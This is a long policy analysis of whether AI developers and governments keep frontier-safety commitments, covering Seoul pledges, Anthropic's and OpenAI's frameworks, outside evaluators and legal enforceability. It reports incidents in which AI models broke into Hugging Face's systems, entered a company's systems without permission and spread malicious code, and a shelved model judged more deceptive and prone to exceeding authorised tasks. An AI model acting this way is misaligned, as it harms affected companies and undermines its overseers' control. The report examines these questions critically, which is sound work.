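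Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One level covers models that could help people with few resources carry out a mass-casualty attack. The company runs tests designed to give an early warning as a model approaches a level. If the model reaches it, the company strengthens its protection against theft of the trained parameters, its safeguards against misuse, or both. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

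In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This describes the problem fairly, but it also gives the company an excuse in advance for not adopting them. The company also said it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that it had not mitigated, but it did not specify whether those authorities were in London or Washington.

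In August 2025, sixty members of both houses of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, published a short safety document about three weeks later, and released a fuller report after that. The signatories wanted the company to publish its safety evaluations on a set schedule and to say which governments and outside experts had tested each model, and when.

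Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. The reply did not make clear when the institute had tested the model. Google had earlier described the March version as experimental, which explained why the documents came later but did not answer the objection that the public should see the tests before using the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results, so Google could argue that it had kept its promise as written, while the parliamentarians could argue that a safety report is much less useful after the release.

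The institute has worked with Google DeepMind since 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding that widened their cooperation from testing to joint research, for example on how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company agreed to share models, data and ideas. This access is valuable and few other governments have similar access, but it is voluntary. The MPs' report warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before a model's release, or action when the public body and the company disagree about its safety.

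If the institute decided that a new Gemini model was too dangerous to release and Google decided that its safeguards were good enough, British ministers could complain publicly and threaten legislation. The complaints would do some damage to Google's reputation. But no law written for the purpose would let ministers order Google to wait, and Google could launch the model from California.

The US government could probably do more, at least for a while. An export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 might deny British researchers access to a Gemini model they had helped build in London. The order's legal basis would be doubtful, as it was in Anthropic's case, but a company with so much business in the United States would have strong reasons to comply before challenging it.

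The American government is therefore better able than the British to stop Google DeepMind, but it is not clear that either could make the company *keep* a promise. Washington acts for its own reasons, and Google's latest pledge to it, in the September accord, is only "morally binding". Britain is more interested in the Seoul commitments, which it helped to write, but lacks the power to enforce them. Parliament could change this by regulating anyone who develops frontier models on British soil, though it would have to consider whether Google would then move its most sensitive work elsewhere.

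### France's return to safety

President Emmanuel Macron used the summit France hosted in February 2025 to shift attention from safety to opportunity and investment, and he secured pledges of more than €109 billion for French AI. He told the audience that a European model of AI would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he chose these themes over safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to EU policy since 2020. More than 1,000 people attended, and much of the discussion of severe risks took place at side events.

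In June 2026 Macron hosted the G7 in Évian, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind invited to lunch. SecurityWeek gives the theme as "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", which still put speed beside safety. Days before the summit, Anthropic had switched off its two best models on Washington's orders. This deepened European distrust of American dominance in AI, which became a more pressing concern.

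European governments wanted Washington to treat them as trusted partners with access to the most advanced models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Diplomats described the conversations as "delicate and evolving". A government asking for access to American models has little leverage over the companies that make them, or over the president, who can block that access.

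France took a firmer position in September, when it held the Security Council's rotating presidency and convened the meeting on AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He described the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which he called a Franco-American platform. He also described separate incidents in which several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were not supposed to have internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. Barrot wrote that the two developers had promised to secure their models better, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident.

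According to Xinhua, Barrot argued at the meeting that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind. This position is closer to Amodei's case for pacing than anything in Burnham's four guardrails is, and it directly contradicts the American position. Barrot did not say who would measure how fast capabilities and safety research were advancing.

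He also asked states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI. He has compared the task with the control of atomic energy, and the phrase that Xinhua used for oversight, *baozhang jiandu*, is also the usual Chinese term for nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The comparison shows how ambitious the French position is, since inspectors with rights of entry would go far beyond a shared set of principles. Much of the preparation is still missing. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with a country's records, but governments have not agreed on what an AI inspector should measure.

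Macron turned to that problem in November, when about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers joined talks in Paris or online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), he said they agreed on better independent and public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools.

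The Paris Call names incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent, while the declaration from the summit 21 months earlier, in 2025, contained almost nothing on them. The Paris Call also cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. But it calls for regulation that is "clear, understandable, and predictable", which European companies also wanted, often because they hoped for less regulation.

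### Mistral's missing framework

Three researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The following year, the company signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework, with thresholds at which it would halt, by the next summit, which the French government was hosting in Paris.

Mistral did not publish a safety framework in time. The evaluation organisation METR surveyed the frameworks that companies had published by March 2025 and found twelve, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere, but none from Mistral. Without a framework, Mistral's promise to halt has little practical meaning, because a foreign official could not tell which capability would make the company stop or check its conduct against a stated limit.

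Mistral could fairly argue that its models were less capable than the leading American ones and so less likely to reach a dangerous threshold. That would justify a short framework with modest tests, but not the lack of any framework, because a company needs some test to know that its models remain below the threshold. Mistral also releases many open-weight models, which it can't withdraw. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave it a second set of commitments, this time to a regulator.

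### How France took Mistral's side in Brussels

The French government's most important intervention for Mistral came in late 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding obligations for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products rely. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, campaigned publicly against the Parliament's approach.

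In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that took much the same position. They proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral stood to gain from this, as did the German developer Aleph Alpha. The final compromise did set obligations for models, with lighter ones for many open-source releases and heavier ones for the most powerful systems. Macron criticized the deal in Toulouse days later, warning that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

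Jean-Noël Barrot, who was France's digital minister during those negotiations, asked the Security Council for global rules on the same class of technology less than three years later, when he was foreign minister.

Barrot could point to the incidents of July 2026 as a good reason for changing his mind. In 2023, no model had broken out of a test environment and robbed another company, and governments ought to respond to new evidence. France had also objected in Brussels to one particular law, which would have applied in Europe but not in America or China. Rules that every country adopted would not put Mistral at the same disadvantage.

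A less flattering explanation fits the facts about as well. France's proposed rules for frontier models would mainly affect American companies, at least at first. Barrot summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to New York to discuss their accidents, and had no comparable incident at Mistral to raise. France can therefore ask for strict rules with little immediate effect on its own developer. It would have to choose between strict rules and Mistral's interests if the common evaluations in the Paris Call found a dangerous capability in an open-weight Mistral model shortly before its release.

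Both Mistral and the French government have continued to press for relief from the AI Act. In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking Brussels to delay the Act's key obligations by two years. That November, France and Germany made a narrower request, for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses, such as software for choosing job applicants. Those rules don't concern biological weapons or loss of control, so France's request is compatible with its diplomacy on frontier models.

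A white paper by Mistral AI puts the company's complaint in more everyday terms, citing overlapping regulations that create "legal quagmires", uncertainty that complicates customer contracts, and procedures that force a chief executive to travel for basic paperwork. A company could want all of this fixed and still support tests for severe risks. But a government that hears mostly about paperwork from its leading developer will find it easier to simplify rules than to add them.

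France has other reasons to protect Mistral. Macron has publicly urged people to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and in December 2025 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to use the company's technology. After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, a French developer whose models no American official could cut off became more valuable. This gives France a security reason to protect Mistral, which conflicts with the security argument for restraining it.

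Mensch's earlier statements suggest he would have little sympathy for the 2026 calls to slow down. In a 2024 interview with *The New York Times*, he compared talk of artificial general intelligence to religious belief and said he did not share it. He worried more about the cultural influence of American AI companies. But the interview is weak evidence of what Mistral would accept now, because it predates the incidents that alarmed Amodei. Mistral also has mixed commercial interests. The waiting periods Amodei proposed would apply to models that advance the frontier, so they might give a company behind the frontier time to catch up, but a limit that applied equally to everyone could keep Mistral behind.

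### Where the two pairs differ

The table compares each government's position in autumn 2026 with its developer's published commitments. It omits military use because neither government clearly differs from its developer on that issue. France buys from Mistral, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons before Britain announced its defence partnership with Washington.

| Question | Britain | Google DeepMind | France | Mistral |
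|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Independent checks abroad; voluntary testing at home | Tests against its own capability levels; shares models with the British institute | Common evaluations and public assessments | Promised tests at Seoul |
| Slowing or halting | People must be able to step in; no agreed limit | Promised at Seoul to halt; some safeguards may depend on rivals | Capabilities should develop in step with control | Promised at Seoul to halt; missed the deadline for setting thresholds |
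| Incident reporting | Developers should report quickly | Aims to tell authorities about serious unmitigated risks | Faster sharing of alerts | No promise at Seoul |
| Verification | Independent experts, possibly inside companies | Outside tests by agreement | Stronger oversight under the UN | Promised at Seoul only to describe any role for outsiders |

Both governments go further than their developers on incident reporting and verification. On halting, Google goes further than Britain, having promised to stop in circumstances that Britain has not yet asked the G20 to define. In France the government goes further, since it has stated a principle that Mistral has given no public sign of applying to its own models.

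The two countries also differ over openness, and each country's position suits its own developer. Burnham told MPs that developers should focus on getting models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones, which is easier for a company like Google that runs its best models on its own servers. The Paris Call wants advanced AI to be "widely available to all". That phrase could mean cheap access through an app, but it fits Mistral's open-weight releases better than Burnham's position does.

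Britain's weakness is easier for other governments to see than France's. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board, and Google DeepMind illustrates why. Britain has offered other countries help from its AI Security Institute, but the institute can examine American models only while the companies and Washington allow it. France is better placed to regulate its own developer, because Mistral is based in Paris and must obey EU law. France has spent three years defending Mistral, and what it asks for when the AI Act is next up for revision will be better evidence than its speeches of whether it would use that power against the company.

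## Do companies keep their published safety commitments?

Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, and British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. The leading American companies do much of what they have promised, at least where outsiders can check. But they write and interpret the promises themselves, and they have loosened some of the most demanding ones.

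### The White House commitments

The most detailed evidence concerns promises made before the Seoul summit. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies' promises included attacking their own models to find dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting trained parameters from theft, paying outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Nine of these 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments at the summit.

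*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. For example, the commitment to protect trained parameters became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

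The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The nine companies that also signed in Seoul averaged about 64%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. A foreign government would therefore learn little about any particular company from the overall average.

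Companies did worst on protecting trained parameters, where eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this category in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Weak protection matters internationally because neither the developer nor its home government can control a stolen model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

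Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of them received the points without making any models that produce audio or images. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. A company that protects its models very well could score zero because it has good reason to keep its methods secret. A point can also overstate how well a company behaved, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did other things that undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the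 detection of child sexual exploitation.

The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. They outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, but without monitoring they could remain in place without having much effect.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework than whether it follows one. In its March 2025 survey, a few weeks after the Seoul deadline, METR found twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the 16 companies that had signed at the summit, and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. Seven of the nine American signatories had a framework, as did three of the other seven (Cohere, Naver and G42). xAI's was only a draft. Companies could largely choose what their frameworks contained, but by this count six of the original signatories had missed the deadline.

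The number of published frameworks in late 2026 is uncertain because the Seoul commitments created no body to track it. It may have risen because California has required large frontier developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, but most of the companies the law affects already had one. The number also doesn't measure quality, so a company that published a strict framework in 2024 and a lenient one in 2026 would count as compliant in both years.

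### How a promise can weaken without being broken

The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains the change publicly. That is sensible, because nobody in 2024 knew which tests and safeguards would work on the models of 2026. But suppose a company promises not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon until it has a particular safeguard, and its next model has that ability before the safeguard is ready. Releasing the model would break the promise, but if the company first adopts an easier safeguard and publishes its reasons, it can release the same model on the same day and still comply with its policy.

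In May 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. The revision, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing the changes, as it has with most revisions, so outsiders could see what the company had given up.

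A company can also make its promise depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this, and Google DeepMind has warned that some of its safeguards might depend on other companies.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

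Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

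Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The new rule allows more flexible responses. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

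In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One executive told TIME more bluntly that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

That reason deserves some weight. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors continued, the dangerous models would still be built, and a relatively cautious company would have less influence over them. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Since then, its competitors had become stronger and it had more to lose by pausing.

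Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had followed each version while it was in force. But anyone who read the 2023 pledge as a promise about what Anthropic would do in a later emergency had good reason to feel misled. Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and it is hard to see how a company can keep that promise without being willing to pause alone.

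On the day version 3.0 took effect, Hegseth told Amodei to drop Anthropic's two limits on military use. Anthropic kept them and lost its Pentagon business. The company withstood heavy pressure from its government in the same week that it gave up a broader promise, partly because of competition. A foreign government may therefore predict Anthropic's actions better from what its rivals do than from what Washington demands.

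The change log in the July version of the policy lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an official who had studied the February text would have been four versions behind by then. Amodei's November pledge to delay some of Anthropic's work is much narrower than the promise the company gave up.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI originally promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company revised its policy. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two risk levels, "high" and "critical". A "high" model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may release it once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "critical" model creates a threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands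 of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

The revision made the policy more precise in some respects. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger and specified which reports its safety advisers would review before a release. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear risks to a category for further research.

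The clause about rivals applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

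OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's model can raise the overall risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. It included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". That condition helps, but it only requires OpenAI to do better than a developer that may be doing very little. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

The clause makes the promise much harder for a foreign government to rely on. Chinese companies release powerful open-weight models, and most of them have published no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If one of those models reached the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards without breaking its policy. A government that relied on OpenAI's promise would also be relying on companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in 2026 when it explained why it could release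 its first Critical model.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach required a pause

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders then asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The framework gives two alternative definitions of Critical for cyberattacks. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

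*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had probably crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough to satisfy the phrase "of all severity levels".

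That loophole exists only in the first definition, because the second has no wording about severity. Under the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new enough, that Hugging Face was not a well-protected target, or that the models had more than a general goal. Any of these might be true. When Nolan asked, OpenAI did not answer the question and promised a technical report instead.

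OpenAI answered indirectly on 1 September, when it called a different model the first it had designated Critical. This implies that it had never rated either model involved in the breach Critical. OpenAI did deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model, which it described as a research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. In practice that stopped work on the prototype, but OpenAI did not say its policy required this.

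A similar dispute had arisen in February, after GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cyberattacks. Critics said the company had left out required safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. The framework's wording slightly favours the critics. Its entry on cyberattacks requires the safeguards for any High model that the company uses internally on a large scale, and mentions long-range autonomy only in describing the danger. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on the same kind of safeguards when a model is High or Critical in any category, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that both conditions must be met.

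### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, another unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. The company says Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

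OpenAI reported that the measures were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The large training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

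OpenAI's framework permitted it to release the model two days after the model received the highest possible danger rating, Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. For a model that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards but not a halt. OpenAI added safeguards in August while it continued smaller-scale training.

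Whether the safeguards were good enough is a separate question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and Astra still failed to refuse roughly one in twelve of the trick requests, so blocking those depended on OpenAI's other filters.

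OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

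### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September, five days after Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down alone when necessary. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

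This is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a product for safety. It was competing closely with Anthropic, and no government had ordered it to wait. But it did not wait long, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI keeps its *published* promises. Jain referred to company standards, and the 2025 framework sets no general minimum standard of honesty or obedience for release. OpenAI seems to have done more than the framework required. A foreign government should welcome this, but it could not have predicted the decision from the framework and could not complain if OpenAI applied a looser standard to the next model.

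### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Embedded evaluators could change that, and the companies have acted fairly quickly on their promises to admit them. Amodei made his promise in September, and Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

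| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The organisations publish independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

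Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison overstates their independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

The terms on redaction are reasonable in principle, because a report that described exactly how a company protects its trained parameters would help thieves. But the company decides what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a removed passage contained a security detail or an embarrassing finding.

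Delayed warnings from evaluators may be the bigger problem at OpenAI. The company released Astra two days after confirming the model's Critical rating, so even a short delay could mean a warning came out after the public had begun using the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that depends on the company for access may find it hard to refuse.

METR works inside both companies, so it can compare how they treat similar dangers. No foreign government can do this from published frameworks. METR could also reveal that a company had reinterpreted a threshold to avoid a pause. But it cannot stop a release, and the announced terms give foreign governments no right to see what a company has redacted.

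## When does a company's promise become legally binding?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the terms on which outside evaluators work inside them, and they can rewrite the safety frameworks they have published. A law can make such promises binding by giving someone the power to punish a company that breaks them. International law almost never gives anyone that power over a company. Laws in California and the European Union now do, and laws in New York and Illinois soon will. A foreign government rarely holds this power itself, so it also needs to know who does.

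### Treaties and contracts

Only states, and international organisations made up of states, can normally make treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, and recognises that every state can make one. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law. A company can sign a contract with a government, but the contract does not bind the company's home state.

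Iran signed a concession with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933, after mediation by the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), because Britain was not a party to the contract and the contract did not regulate relations between the two states. Similarly, if Anthropic promised Japan early access to its models in a contract, Japan would gain rights against Anthropic but not against the United States.

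### When a state's own words bind it

A state can bind itself without a treaty by making a public promise. The leading example is the case New Zealand and Australia brought against France in 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part. In June 1974 the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the tests that summer would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". The French president dropped this qualification at a press conference in July, and in October the defence minister confirmed that he too had left it out.

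The International Court of Justice (1974) decided by nine votes to six that France had given an assurance, although New Zealand's prime minister had still thought otherwise. The court therefore found that New Zealand's claim no longer had any purpose. The judges held that a state binds itself when it makes a public declaration and intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or offers anything in return. They based this on good faith, since other states are entitled to rely on such a declaration. But they also held that courts should read a state's words narrowly when those words limit its freedom.

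The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later turned this reasoning into ten guiding principles in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006). Under these principles, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries because of their office. Other representatives can do so only if authorized, and only within their own field. The declaration must be clear and specific. The state can't withdraw it arbitrarily, and whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

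### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Another set of rules, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, determines when a state is responsible for what a private company does. A state is not normally responsible for private conduct, but two exceptions could matter for AI.

Under article 5, a state is responsible for what a company does when exercising governmental authority that the law has given it. If a private railway has police powers, for example, its policing counts as the state's conduct but its ticket sales do not. AI developers currently have no such powers. The certification body that Google has proposed might qualify if Congress gave it the power to block a release, even though the industry would fund it.

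Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. General influence is not enough. In a case about American support for the Nicaraguan contras, the International Court of Justice held that heavy funding did not make the United States responsible for all the rebels' acts, and that Nicaragua would have to show effective control over the particular operations. A Pentagon contract therefore doesn't make OpenAI's ordinary conduct attributable to the United States, and an industry ministry's support for voluntary commitments doesn't make DeepSeek's conduct attributable to China. Article 8 does cover conduct under a specific order, as when Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026 on the Commerce Department's instructions.

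### Two invented statements

Suppose the chief executive of an American developer tells the UN Security Council, "We will not release any model that fails the published biological weapons test, and UN inspectors may check." A foreign minister then says, "From 1 January, my government will prohibit every company under its jurisdiction from releasing a model that fails that test."

The chief executive's promise is clear and specific, but it creates no obligation for the United States because the speaker does not represent the country. Articles 5 and 8 cover whether a state is responsible for conduct that breaks its existing obligations. They do not allow a company to create new ones on the state's behalf. If the company released a model that failed the test, other governments could complain to the US government but could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

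The foreign minister's promise would probably bind the country if the circumstances showed that the country intended to be bound. The minister has the authority to make such a promise, and it specifies the conduct, the test and the date. A later government could not simply drop it. Withdrawal would look more arbitrary if another country had suspended its own AI programme in reliance on the promise. If a rival state had since released many models that failed the test, the minister's successor could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally.

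Few real statements about AI are as definite as this one. Trump spoke as a head of state when he promised the General Assembly that he would be "very careful", but nobody could say what conduct would break that promise. Amodei's promise to slow down "as much as necessary" was equally vague, and he could not speak for the United States.

Even a binding declaration may be hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Other states could still protest or retaliate, and they would have a stronger legal argument than if a company had broken its promise.

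### California's duty to follow a published framework

Domestic law can be more useful because a legislature can order a company to keep a promise it made voluntarily. California's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has done this since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The definitions are not limited to American companies.

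California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, and comply with, a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its trained parameters. If the developer doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company's framework promises an outside test before any model above a certain threshold is released. Skipping the test would damage the company's reputation under the Seoul commitments, but it would also break the law under SB 53.

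In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, SB 53, as well as its own framework. OpenAI denied that its framework required the missing safeguards. Ambiguous wording in a company's promise can therefore give it a defence against such a claim.

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the promises. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later, although it must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release. While SB 53 was in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

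Foreign officials may know a company's voluntary policy better than its legally binding one. Anthropic, for example, described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. A foreign government that wants to know which of Anthropic's promises California can enforce should start with that framework.

SB 53 also applies to some statements outside the framework. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to a chief executive who falsely claimed that a test had taken place. It would be much harder to use against one who sincerely promised to slow down and later changed course.

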